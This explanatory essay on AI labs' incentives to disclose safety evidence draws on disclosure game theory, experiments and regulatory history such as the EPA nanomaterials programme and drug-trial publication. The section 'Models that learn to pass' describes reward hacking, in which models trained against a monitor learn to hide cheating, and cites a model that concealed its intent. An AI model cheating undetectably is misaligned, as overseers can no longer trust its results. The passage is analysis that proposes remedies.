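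If a register lets the regulator see every result, the regulator will withdraw all the inconclusive models along with the 16 proven dangerous. The lab would lose 18 safe models to remove 40 dangerous ones, and it values removing those 40 only as much as keeping 10 safe ones. So it doesn't test, and all 100 models stay in use. If the lab can test in private, it does, reports the 16 models proven dangerous and says nothing about the rest. The regulator can work out that 60 of the remaining 84 (71 per cent) are safe, and leaves all 84 in use. Both the lab and the regulator are better off than if all 100 had stayed in use.

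A lab with a threshold of 40 per cent would run the test even with the regulator watching, because it cares more about removing the dangerous models. The regulator then does better with a register, since it can also withdraw the 42 models with inconclusive results. More generally, Herresthal shows that openness helps the regulator when its standards are close to the company's, but can hurt it when their standards are far apart and the regulator is already inclined to leave the product on the market.

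As a compromise, the regulator can inspect records at random. In the example, it could check up to a third of the lab's records without discouraging the lab from testing. Lichtig and Mass (2024), in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, also find that randomness helps when the receiver of the evidence can run its own test. The receiver's best test includes a random element because it must also leave the sender willing to disclose, even though the most informative test would have none.

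Private testing has this advantage only if the lab would act on very bad news. A lab that wanted to deploy its model no matter how dangerous it was would not report the 16.

### Models that learn to pass

Even a complete set of test records can be falsely reassuring if training has taught the model to hide what the tests look for. Developers who find a model cheating on its tasks often penalise it in training each time a monitor, which may be another AI model, catches it. Hochberg argues that this works like natural selection and can favour cheating that the monitor misses. In the same way, the immune system destroys the tumour cells it recognises and can leave behind the ones it doesn't.

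Suppose successful cheating earns a reward of 1, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating but only 30 per cent of hidden cheating. If the model loses the reward when caught, open cheating earns 0.1 on average and hidden cheating earns 0.7. Hidden cheating is therefore better rewarded unless hiding lowers the average reward by more than 0.6. Honest work can still earn the most on tasks the model is likely to solve, so the danger is mostly in tasks it is unlikely to solve. If the model learns to hide its cheating, the monitor raises fewer alarms, and the developer may conclude that the problem is fixed. Hochberg cites an experiment in which a reasoning model kept cheating after prolonged training with this kind of penalty but no longer revealed its intent.

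This problem affects mandatory reporting as much as voluntary disclosure, because the lab itself may not know that its clean record is misleading. Hochberg recommends removing the reward for cheating, whether or not it is detected, and rewarding models for honestly reporting that a task can't be solved. Developers should also check the result with a monitor that wasn't used in training, and report incidents, fixes and independent checks to an independent body.

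The model is about training AI systems, but a regulator's penalties could have a similar effect on companies. If a lab were penalized only for the bad results that the regulator saw, it would have a reason to test in ways that showed the regulator fewer of them.

### Warnings that rivals read

A lab that publishes evidence of danger may also reveal to competitors that it is ahead. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that has found a dangerous capability in its AI model and can publish proof of it. The warning lets outsiders take precautions, such as patching software. It also reaches a rival lab, which knows that advanced models produce such findings more often. The rival either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up.

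In Ding's numerical example, a lab that finds a hazard has a 70 per cent chance of being advanced. The rival gains 10 by speeding up if the lab is advanced, and nothing otherwise. Either way, it loses 3 by speeding up, and another 3 if the hazard is confirmed, because an accident would hurt the rival too. After a warning, it therefore speeds up only if it thinks the lab is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and any other lab loses 1. A lab gains 4 by issuing a warning, but reporting also makes it lose an amount that could be anything from 0 to 12.

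If the rival never sped up in response to warnings, both kinds of lab would issue them equally often. Advanced labs would then issue 70 per cent of warnings, and the rival would want to speed up. If it always sped up, advanced labs would issue a warning only when reporting cost them less than 1, while other labs would do so up to a cost of 3. Advanced labs would then issue only 44 per cent of warnings, too few to make speeding up worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. Advanced labs report 18 per cent of the hazards they find and other labs report 28 per cent, so exactly 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced labs, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not.

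Advanced labs, which a regulator has most reason to watch, therefore withhold a larger share of the hazards they find. Paying labs to warn does bring in more reports, but it also makes the rival react more often. Of the 4 that a warning is worth in the example, 0.75 is the lab's own benefit from a lower risk of accident, and the other 3.25 is an outside reward. Ding varies the reward:

| Value of a warning to the lab | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Share of public warnings from advanced labs | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
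|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no reward) | 11% | 60% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (best reward) | 38% | 60% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 61% | 60% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 100% | 61% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 8% | 60% | −0.159 |

A moderate reward makes accidents less likely, but a large one makes them more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. A regulator might not notice the change, because the mix of labs issuing warnings stays almost the same. With no reward, warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the lab shares in the losses from an accident and so would not issue a warning that did more harm than good. Ding notes that this guarantee could fail if a warning protected the lab's own users but set off a race that endangered other people.

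The confidential channel in the last row lets a lab tell defenders about the hazard without the rival finding out. It reaches fewer defenders, so a report through it is worth 3.75 to the lab instead of 4. An advanced lab loses 3 if the rival speeds up to chase it. If the rival does this after more than one public warning in 12, the expected loss exceeds 0.25 and all the advanced labs switch to the confidential channel. With this channel available, advanced labs report 31 per cent of the hazards they find, and about a third of those reports are confidential.

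The model supports mandatory reporting only if the reports stay confidential. If a law made labs publish every hazard, 70 per cent of the warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would speed up every time. Ding suggests combining voluntary public warnings with mandatory evaluation logs that an oversight body or outside evaluator keeps confidential. A mandate could also change which tests labs run. Ding cites a 2026 paper by Friehe and Schulte on how this depends on liability, what outsiders can observe and whether the risks of different products are correlated.

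There is some evidence that labs watch each other this closely. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But it isn't clear from public records whether Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos changed OpenAI's release schedule. The announcement also included capability test results, so rivals didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning alone.

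Rivals can also respond to bad news by innovating less. In *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, Kao and Cunningham (2026) studied what happened after the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld reports of medical device problems in 2019. Innovation in the affected markets fell by 17 per cent, mainly because of what firms learned about their competitors' products.

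### Disclosing to keep a law away

Labs may also disclose to convince legislators that a reporting law is unnecessary. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms competing for an investor's money. Each firm commits to how accurate its reports will be before it knows what they will say, so it cannot choose which results to show. A regulator then imposes full disclosure only if the benefit to investors exceeds the cost of the law.

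Firms often disclose just enough to stop the regulator from acting. If a law would bring benefits of 10 and cost 3, firms can prevent it by providing information worth 7. The public is then as well off as it would have been under the law.

The threat of a law requiring full disclosure sometimes leaves an investor better off than the law itself would. Suppose that each of two firms has a 54 per cent chance of success, and returns 1 for each unit invested if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A safe alternative returns 0.50. Without any information, the investor earns 0.54 on average. If one firm reports its prospects exactly, the investor can switch to the other after bad news and earns 0.79. If both report exactly, the investor earns 0.89, but a law requiring this would cost 0.15 and leave only 0.74. Once one firm discloses fully, the regulator therefore has no reason to pass the law, since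 the investor already earns 0.79. The other firm can do well by revealing little, because it gets all the money whenever the first reports bad news.

Voluntary disclosure can also break down when success is less likely than failure, because the firm that discloses more then does worse than the one that discloses less, and each would prefer the other to satisfy the regulator. Suijs and Wielhouwer describe an attempt at self-regulation by Dutch property funds. The regulator asked for 75 per cent of funds to take part, but after five years there was still no satisfactory agreement. Among AI labs, one company's detailed reports could similarly reduce the pressure on the others.

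Legislators should therefore be careful about treating good voluntary disclosure as proof that they don't need a law. Suijs and Wielhouwer cite Merino and Neimark's argument that American companies disclosed information before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 partly to avoid stricter regulation. If labs disclose because of the threat of a law, they may disclose less once it passes. The more a reporting law would cost to enforce, the less labs have to reveal to prevent it, and if it would cost more than it was worth, they could ignore the threat.

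## Laboratory experiments on disclosure

Nearly every model so far assumes that the regulator draws the right conclusions from both what a lab discloses and what it leaves out. Experiments have tested this assumption on volunteers, using coloured urns and secret numbers instead of safety tests. The results are therefore evidence about how people reason, and applying them to AI labs requires a further inference.

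### Three balls out of fifty

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to a lab choosing which test results to show. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow and holds balls marked A, B, C or D. A red urn is like a safe model, and the balls are like test results. In a red urn, 45 per cent of the balls are As and 10 per cent are Ds. In a yellow urn, these two shares are reversed. The sender sees the urn's colour and *N* balls from it, and may show the receiver up to *K* of them. The receiver then states how likely the urn is to be red, from 0 to 100. The sender earns more the higher this number is, whatever the urn's colour, while the receiver earns more the more accurate it is.

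The players were 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each played 30 rounds in one role, with randomly assigned partners. *K* was 1 or 3, and *N* was equal to *K*, 10 or 50, which made six versions of the game. Each student played one version and knew its *K* and *N*. A sender could earn at most $1.20 in a round, and students took home $30.51 on average, including $10 for turning up. The results come from the last 15 rounds, after players had had time to learn.

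How strongly an A indicates a red urn depends on *N*, the number of balls the sender can choose from. If the sender has only one ball, an A makes a red urn 82 per cent likely. If the sender can pick the best of 50, they will almost always have an A to show from either kind of urn, so the receiver should still put the chance of a red urn at about 50 per cent.

| Balls the sender may show | Share of permitted balls shown | Average grade | Receivers' overestimate (points) | Correlation: theory | Correlation: ideal receiver | Correlation: real receivers |
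|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Grades run from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, and a missing ball counts as a D. Balls picked at random would average 2.5. The correlations between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess measure how much the receiver learns. The "ideal receiver" column shows what someone who reasoned perfectly could have learned from these senders.

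When senders had no more balls than they could show, they hid about a third of them. Theory allows them to hide Ds, because a receiver should treat a missing ball as a D anyway, but these senders also hid better balls. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they almost always showed as many as they could and picked good ones. 56 per cent of senders exactly matched a perfectly selective sender's choices in at least 80 per cent of the later rounds.

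In theory, a larger pool can make the evidence more informative. Receivers should learn more from three balls chosen out of ten than from three out of three, because a sender who can't find three good balls among ten very probably has a yellow urn. With 50 balls, almost any sender can find three good ones, so receivers should learn little from seeing them. The senders' choices followed this pattern, but the actual receivers gained little when the pool grew from three to ten.

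### Receivers who adjust too little

Receivers understood that senders were choosing what to show. Their average guess after seeing a single A fell from 82 when the sender had one ball to 64 when the sender had 50. But they did not adjust enough, and their average guess was too high in every version.

Farina and colleagues compared mistakes about hidden evidence with mistakes about selected evidence. When senders had no larger pool to select from, receivers who saw no balls guessed 10 to 15 points too high. When senders could select, receivers who saw the full number of balls guessed 5 to 12 points too high. The mistakes were similar in size, but selection caused more error overall because it happened in nearly every round. Both mistakes fit a simple model in which some receivers reason correctly, while the rest take a ball at face value and draw no conclusion from a missing one.

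A regulator that has learned to be suspicious of gaps in a system card could still be too trusting of a card that looks complete.

### Senders who would rather not mislead

In the version with one ball out of 50, an ideal receiver could have learned far more than theory predicts (a correlation of 0.38 instead of 0.06), because a minority of senders were what Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red. When it was yellow, they held back the As that would have misled the receiver, and often showed their worst balls instead. They made up 9 per cent of senders in the version with three balls out of ten and 17 per cent with three out of 50.

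Their scruples lowered their earnings to 32 points a round in the first of these versions, compared with 60 for the selective majority, and to 51 in the second, compared with 65.

It would be risky for a regulator to count on the same restraint from a company. A student who shows a bad ball loses a few cents and answers to nobody. The person who prepares a lab's disclosure has to consider managers, lawyers and shareholders, and several people may be involved in the decision before anything is published. But one employee who dislikes misleading people may be enough to get a hidden result disclosed. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because its senders acted alone.

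### What a mandate would change

In this game, a disclosure mandate would require the sender to show exactly *K* balls. Senders already do this when the pool is 10 or 50, so the mandate would change very little.

Where *K* equals *N*, a mandate would stop senders from hiding bad balls, but it would also force deception-averse senders to disclose misleading As they would otherwise hold back. Farina and colleagues simulated the effect of a mandate in the one-ball version. The correlation would stay at 0.32 if receivers kept guessing as before, and would rise to 0.34 if they found unselected evidence easier to read and guessed correctly on average.

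This is evidence against a quota of results, but it has little bearing on a duty to hand over the whole record. Receivers who could see everything learned much more from three balls than from one (0.59 versus 0.31), so a law that gave a regulator all 50 results might help a great deal, though no version of the experiment tested this.

Farina and colleagues also conclude that requiring senders to show more (raising *K*) always helps the receiver. Their data support this well for a pool of ten. For a pool of 50, the correlation that real receivers achieved fell from 0.23 when senders showed one ball to 0.15 when they showed three. The difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to expect much benefit from asking a lab for three favourable results instead of one. Naming the results a sender must show shrinks the pool, which has mixed effects in both the theory and the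 data.

### Silence taken for an average result

The older experiments leave selection out and test unravelling directly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), the sender has a secret number and can either reveal it or say nothing. The receiver guesses the number, and the sender wants the guess to be high. If unravelling worked, only senders with the lowest number would stay silent. Instead, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. They expected receivers to guess too high when the sender said nothing, and on average they were right.

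*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on this design, using numbers from 1 to 5. Senders revealed 57.2 per cent of all numbers but only 16.5 per cent of the 1s and 2s. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if silence were uninformative. If the five numbers came up equally often, nearly four in five silent senders had a 1 or a 2, and a guess of about 2 would have been much closer.

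Receivers' credulity only partly explains why senders withhold information. Farina and Leccese note that in an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, some senders kept quiet when they should have disclosed, even though the receiver was a computer and so couldn't be naive. A regulator that announced its scepticism in advance might therefore get more disclosure, but not full disclosure.

Jin and colleagues found that players were not sceptical enough when they had no repeated feedback, but in several experiments the mistakes tended to fade as players learned the results of earlier rounds. An AI regulator has fewer chances to learn. It deals with a handful of labs that each release a few major models a year, and it may never find out what a missing test would have shown.

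Farina and Leccese then gave senders two numbers, either of which they could reveal. A sender who reveals only one invites receivers to ask why, as would a lab that published its cyber results but not its biological ones. The disclosure rate for 1s and 2s doubled to 33.4 per cent, and the overall rate rose to 65 per cent. Senders said they expected receivers to be more suspicious of a gap, but receivers were no more suspicious than before.

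A regulator could use this by asking labs to report results under fixed headings, so that a blank stands out. But the gain in the experiment arose because senders mistakenly expected blanks to count against them. Labs that dealt with the same officials every year might learn that blanks went unpunished, and the effect would then depend on the officials learning to treat blanks as bad news.

### Vague answers and mixed motives

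A sender that can't lie may still be able to be vague. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann let senders disclose a range that contained the truth. If some receivers may be naive, theory predicts that the sender will rule out every value worse than the truth but none that are better. A lab whose model had a safety of 0.6 would say "at least 0.6". A sceptical reader takes this to mean exactly 0.6, as with the label on Grossman's box of apples, but a naive one assumes a higher value. Senders in the experiment used this strategy, and it systematically misled some receivers.

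When the experimenters allowed only exact statements, senders disclosed less often, but receivers understood more overall, and naive receivers gained most. So a regulator seeking safety evidence should ask for a number where one exists. It is less clear whether this advice applies to evidence about how much regulation a lab can bear, because ranges allowed both the labs and the regulator to gain in the halving-bands example.

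In these games every sender wants the same thing, but Hagenbach and Perez-Richet varied the senders' motives in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*. They represented each game as a graph, in which an arrow runs from one type of sender to another if the first would like the receiver to mistake it for the second. Senders disclosed fully when their interests matched the receiver's and used vague messages otherwise. Senders did better, and receivers worse, in games where the arrows formed a loop.

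If there is a loop, a vague message may have no obvious worst reading. The earlier example of the two rulebooks is a loop. A regulator could face one if some labs wanted to seem more dangerous than they were, for instance to win a government contract, while others wanted to seem safer.

Players' choices largely fitted a model in which people discard plainly bad options, assume that others do the same, and repeat the process. This reasoning is simpler than an equilibrium requires, so people may not find the more complex equilibria of Ali and colleagues.

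### Approving on a result the applicant chose

Many regulatory decisions are yes-or-no. Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, studied a persuader who wants a decision-maker to approve a project. The 2019 working-paper version, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, describes the game. A treatment is equally likely to work or fail at each of two sites. A researcher tests it at one site, and an evaluator sees the result but not which site it came from. Approval is worth the share of sites where the treatment works, minus a cost *k*.

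If the researcher picks one of the two sites blindly, a success means that the treatment works at three quarters of sites on average. But if the researcher has secretly learned whether the treatment works at one site, they test it there if it does and at the other site if it doesn't. The success rate then rises from one half to three quarters, but a success means that the treatment works at only two thirds of sites on average. A failure means that it works at neither site.

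When *k* is 0.3, the researcher's secret knowledge raises the evaluator's average payoff from 0.225 to 0.275, because failures have become conclusive. When *k* is 0.7, a success no longer justifies approval. A rational evaluator rejects everything and gets 0, instead of the 0.025 it would get from blind testing. A credulous evaluator still believes that a success implies a probability of three quarters, so it approves and loses 0.025 on average.

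In the experiment, researchers manipulated the evidence as predicted, and evaluators did not allow for it adequately. In the working paper, evaluators nevertheless gained from manipulation when they leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral, and lost when they leaned against approval. Researchers always gained, although theory predicts that they would sometimes lose when facing a rational evaluator. A regulator of frontier AI that demands strong proof of safety is like an evaluator who leans against approval (a high *k*), whom selected evidence harms most.

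Degan and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego in which senders chose a disclosure rule before learning their information and had some chance of revising it afterwards. When evidence was verifiable, senders revealed less the more firmly the rule bound them. Labs that write their own disclosure commitments could likewise commit to disclosing only what suits them.

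### The regulator's guarantee

A fully rational regulator can't be worse off for hearing voluntary evidence, because it can always ignore it, so its payoff in the burden example never falls below 1/4.

A credulous regulator has no such guarantee. Suppose labs show it only their highest estimates of what regulation would cost them, and it believes that their limits run from 0 to 1/2 when they run from 0 to 1. It then sets a burden of 1/4 instead of 1/2, which reduces its payoff from 1/4 to 3/16.

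In the urn game, a receiver who ignores all evidence and always guesses 50 per cent has an average squared error of 0.25. If every sender could produce an A from 50 balls, a receiver who took each A at face value would guess 82 per cent and have an error of 0.35. In that case, even the real receivers' average guess of 64 per cent would give an error of 0.27, slightly worse than ignoring the evidence. The deception-averse senders made the evidence in the actual experiment more useful than this, but the labs a regulator deals with may not be as averse to deception.

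Students playing for about a dollar a round may be more credulous than a government agency, which can employ statisticians, compare labs and take months over a decision. But an agency can also be short of staff or under political pressure to believe good news. It is just as uncertain whether companies would behave like the student senders, since a company with billions at stake has more reason to look for an advantage. The experiments are better evidence that people tend to make these mistakes than of how large the mistakes would be in a real agency.

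Receivers in the urn game also had an easier task than AI regulators do, because everyone knew how many balls the sender had, while a regulator seldom knows how many tests a lab has run.

### When the receiver names the price

Most of these receivers only guess a number or give a verdict. A few experiments come closer to the regulator's problem of using the evidence to set terms.

*Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets* (Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, 1999) reports an experiment in which sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers did not. Buyers named a price, which the seller could refuse. Under one rule, sellers could announce any set of possible qualities. Under an antifraud rule, the set had to include the true one, which is the same kind of evidence that Ali and colleagues assume. Both rules made the market more efficient than no communication, but when sellers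 were free to exaggerate, buyers often overpaid. The antifraud rule raised efficiency further and ended the transfer of wealth from buyers to sellers. This is encouraging for voluntary disclosure of evidence that a lab can't fake, though a buyer cares directly about an asset's quality, while a regulator doesn't care directly about a lab's tolerance for regulation.

Pecorino and Van Boening (2015), in *Costly voluntary disclosure in a screening game*, considered another parallel case, a lawsuit in which the plaintiff can pay to prove the strength of the case before the defendant makes a settlement offer. In theory no plaintiff will pay, because the defendant will offer only what the plaintiff could expect from a trial and keep everything the settlement saves. They point out that this prediction could fail if a sense of fairness leaves the plaintiff a share of the savings. A regulator that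 felt bound to treat candid labs decently would likewise give them a reason to disclose.

The incentives change when the informed side makes the offer. *Costly Voluntary Disclosure in a Signaling Game* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2019) tests this case with plaintiffs who know how strong their cases are. In theory, every plaintiff with a strong case should disclose and every plaintiff with a weak one should stay silent. In the experiment, 67 per cent of plaintiffs with strong cases disclosed and 75 per cent of those with weak cases stayed silent. A regulator that treated silence as proof of weakness would therefore have misjudged a third of the plaintiffs with strong cases.

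*Bargaining with Voluntary Disclosure and Endogenous Matching* reports an experiment in which one side could disclose before the two sides negotiated. Informed players of the low type disclosed to keep the talks from breaking down. Labs with low limits do the same in the truth-leaning equilibrium of the burden example. When players could disclose before choosing partners, high types also disclosed if it would win them a better partner. Labs that can choose which country to deploy in first might have a similar motive.

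No published experiment seems to have tested Ali and colleagues' game, with a spread of limits, provable ranges and a receiver who sets the burden. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Volunteers might well discover something like the halving bands, which need only a few simple messages, but would be much less likely to find the equilibria built from hundreds of narrow intervals.

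## The record of voluntary reporting in other industries

Regulators in other industries have asked companies for evidence about risks before deciding what to require of them. The closest parallel to frontier AI is nanomaterials, which have structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size. In the 2000s, companies were putting them into sunscreen, clothing and paint before anyone had established whether they were safe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide how to regulate them but knew much less about them than the companies did.

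### A request with little behind it

In January 2008, the EPA invited companies to volunteer what they knew about their materials under its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008). In the basic part of the program, companies would send existing data within six months, including data on hazards, uses and workers' exposure. In the in-depth part, they would sponsor new tests under a plan agreed with the agency. The EPA estimated that a basic response would take about 154 hours and an in-depth one 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. It based its estimates on 240 basic responses and 15 in-depth ones.

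The EPA offered volunteers little in return. It would protect their trade secrets, might give them feedback, and would acknowledge them on its website. Some commenters had asked it to excuse volunteers from future reporting rules, and others had asked it to waive penalties for volunteers who discovered they should already have notified the agency of a new chemical. The EPA refused to exempt anyone from the law for taking part.

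Companies that stayed away had little to fear. The EPA said only that it would consider the data from the first six months when deciding whether to use its legal powers. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, had sat on the agency's advisory committee. He recalls in *Nano Confessions* that, more than three years before the agency's first review of the programme, a diverse group of stakeholders had urged it to develop mandatory reporting rules as a backstop and to limit the basic part to six months. The EPA launched the programme without developing those rules.

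The Environmental Protection Agency's legal powers were also weak. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Hibernation* points out that under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American chemicals law, the agency could use its reporting rules to collect only existing data on health effects. To order new tests, it first had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without test results.

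### What companies sent in

EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) shows that 16 companies and trade associations had reported 91 materials by the July 2008 deadline. By December, 29 had reported 123 materials. If each material counts as one response, that is about half of the 240 responses the agency had assumed. Four companies had joined the in-depth part of the program. Agency staff had by then contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoken at over 30 meetings. The agency concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

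Most submissions described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment. The EPA still called the programme a success, because in under a year it had learned a good deal that it would not otherwise have known. This is partly fair, since the EPA did learn what some companies were making, but it learned very little about whether those materials were dangerous.

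The agency also estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported. Nobody had a complete list of these materials, so staff compared the submissions with a trade database and an inventory of consumer products. The database didn't separate commercial materials from those sold for research, and the inventory relied on manufacturers' own claims. Both included products outside the law's scope. The count also treated different sizes of the same chemical as different materials. The gap was smaller when counted by chemical. The submissions covered 28 of the 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form, although companies reported commercial production of only 15 of those 28.

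Critics also gave different totals. EDF's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) referred to more than 1,000 materials likely in commercial production, while Denison first wrote 1,600 and then corrected it to 1,800. The 90 per cent figure is therefore rough, but on any of these counts companies had not reported most of the materials on the market.

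Even among the companies that took part, the EPA could not tell which had reported all their nanomaterials. EDF said it had predicted this problem because the programme wasn't designed to measure completeness. Asking each company how many nanomaterials it made might have helped, even if the company described only some of them.

### Why silence was safe

Unravelling works only if a company loses something by staying silent. Here, a silent company could keep selling its product on the same terms, whatever the agency suspected. The equivalent in Grossman's example would be a shopper who believes an unlabelled box is empty but has to pay full price for it anyway.

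Disclosure, however, could leave a company worse off. The EPA found that 18 of the volunteered materials might legally be new chemicals, which require notice before manufacture. Technology Law Source's *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009) said that several companies should be relieved by the agency's disclaimer that its findings were not official policy. But the EPA also reported that the programme had helped it follow up with several companies that needed to file notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes. A company deciding whether to volunteer could see that its evidence might bring new obligations and was unlikely to remove any. This resembles Ali and colleagues' first assumption, that full revelation never helps the sender.

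Other explanations fit the figures too. Responding took weeks of work, as in the models where disclosure is costly. Many companies probably had no toxicity studies to send, as in Dye's model, and didn't want to pay for any. The participation figures don't show how much each explanation mattered, but they do show that a request with no reward for answering and no penalty for ignoring it brought in little of the evidence the agency most needed.

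### The mandatory rule of 2017

The agency ended the programme in December 2009 and began work on mandatory rules. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011) found two of these rules still awaiting approval from the White House budget office two years later. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) records that the agency proposed a reporting rule in April 2015 and issued it in January 2017, nine years after asking for volunteers. The rule took effect that August, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. Nobody can say how much sooner it would have come without the voluntary programme, since most of the delay came after the programme ended.

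The rule required companies to report what they knew about each material, including the quantity they made, how people might be exposed to it and any existing health studies. They did not have to run tests. They had a year to report current materials, and normally had to report new ones at least 135 days before making them. eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured or processed at the nanoscale*, the government's online text of the rule, lists the exemptions, which include companies with annual sales below $11 million and most materials already notified as new chemicals since 2005. Companies also did not have to repeat information they had given to the voluntary programme, a small reward for volunteering that came nine years too late to influence anyone's decision.

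When it issued the mandatory rule, the EPA expected 3,129 reports in the first three years (EPA 2017). By May 2025, after almost eight years, it had received 90, only one of them in the previous twelve months, according to OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026). That was less than 3 per cent of the forecast, and fewer than the 123 materials that companies had once reported voluntarily.

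This doesn't mean that voluntary reporting works better than mandatory reporting. The rule exempted much of what companies had already reported, and many of the materials they had volunteered existed only for research. But these exemptions don't explain why the agency's forecast was so far off, because the agency knew about them when it made the forecast. It may have greatly overestimated the size of the industry, or many companies that should have reported may not have done so, and the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell which.

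The rule was hard to apply. The law firm Wiley wrote in *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* that companies still could not easily tell whether they had to report. Different forms of one material could need separate reports. A form could count as separate if the company had changed its process on purpose, the average particle size had shifted by more than seven standard deviations, and at least one of four other properties had shifted as much. Under an AI reporting law, it would be similarly hard to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

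Another part of the same law has produced more. Since 2005, the EPA has reviewed almost 300 notices of new nanoscale chemicals, which companies must submit before they start manufacturing. Because data on these materials are limited, the agency's orders restrict how companies may make and use them. According to the OECD, the restrictions include requirements for protective equipment, bans on releases into surface water, and limits on uses other than those in the notice. A company with limited evidence therefore gets stricter terms, which should give it a reason to produce better evidence. This comes much closer than the voluntary programme did to the conditions for unravelling. However, the EPA Office of Inspector General warned that the law did not require companies to test a chemical before submitting it, and that the agency could miss risks that companies did not disclose.

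### Requests backed by a threat

Britain opened its own voluntary scheme for nanomaterials in September 2006 and had received 11 submissions by late 2008, nine from industry and two from universities. The EPA said it had learned from other countries' schemes that volunteers needed confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. Its own programme had all three, but most of the market still went unreported.

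An earlier EPA programme, the High Production Volume Challenge, did better. In 1998, the agency began asking manufacturers for basic hazard data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. The agency warned that it might order tests on any chemical no company volunteered to cover. By 2007, companies had agreed to sponsor more than 2,200 of the chemicals, either directly or through a parallel international programme. In 2006, the agency ordered tests on 17 of the others.

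This threat was easier to believe than the one behind the nanomaterials programme. The law also let the EPA order tests without evidence of a likely hazard if companies made a chemical in substantial quantities and many people might be exposed to it. That was much easier to show for a chemical produced by the million pounds than for a new nanomaterial. Companies took part for roughly four fifths of the chemicals but perhaps a tenth of the nanomaterials, as one would expect if firms volunteer to avoid being forced to, as in the model of Suijs and Wielhouwer.

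But the two programmes differed in other ways. The 1998 request mostly concerned familiar products of large companies, which could share the cost of testing and often had old studies on file. The industry's main trade association had helped set up the programme. Nanomaterials came partly from small firms with no experience of chemicals law. Sponsorship in the 1998 programme was also only a promise to supply data, and some companies were slow to keep it. The comparison suggests that a credible threat helps, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference was due to the threat.

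The Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to tell the EPA promptly about any evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but they had often failed to do so. In 1991, another EPA programme offered fixed penalties, capped at $1 million per company, to companies that searched their files and handed over what they had missed. More than 120 companies signed up and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports.

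The episode shows how much evidence companies can withhold under a mandatory rule when nobody checks. It also supports the earlier point about commitment, because companies knew the maximum penalty for confessing and risked much larger fines if they stayed silent. Once a company had reached that maximum, it could submit more studies without further penalty, so some may have sent in everything that was even slightly relevant. The number of documents is therefore a poor measure of how much danger companies had concealed, and nobody knows how many more they never submitted.

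### Drug trials before and after registration

Drug companies have to show regulators trial results that they may prefer not to publish, so researchers can compare what regulators saw with what journals published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51 per cent of all 74 trials positive.

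This is the selection problem from the urn experiment, but with real companies and a known number of trials. The FDA could see the whole record because companies needed its approval to sell the drugs, while doctors had only what companies and researchers chose to publish. Of all these cases, this one most directly supports requiring a complete record, although it covers only one class of drugs and doesn't show how a regulator would have fared with the published trials alone.

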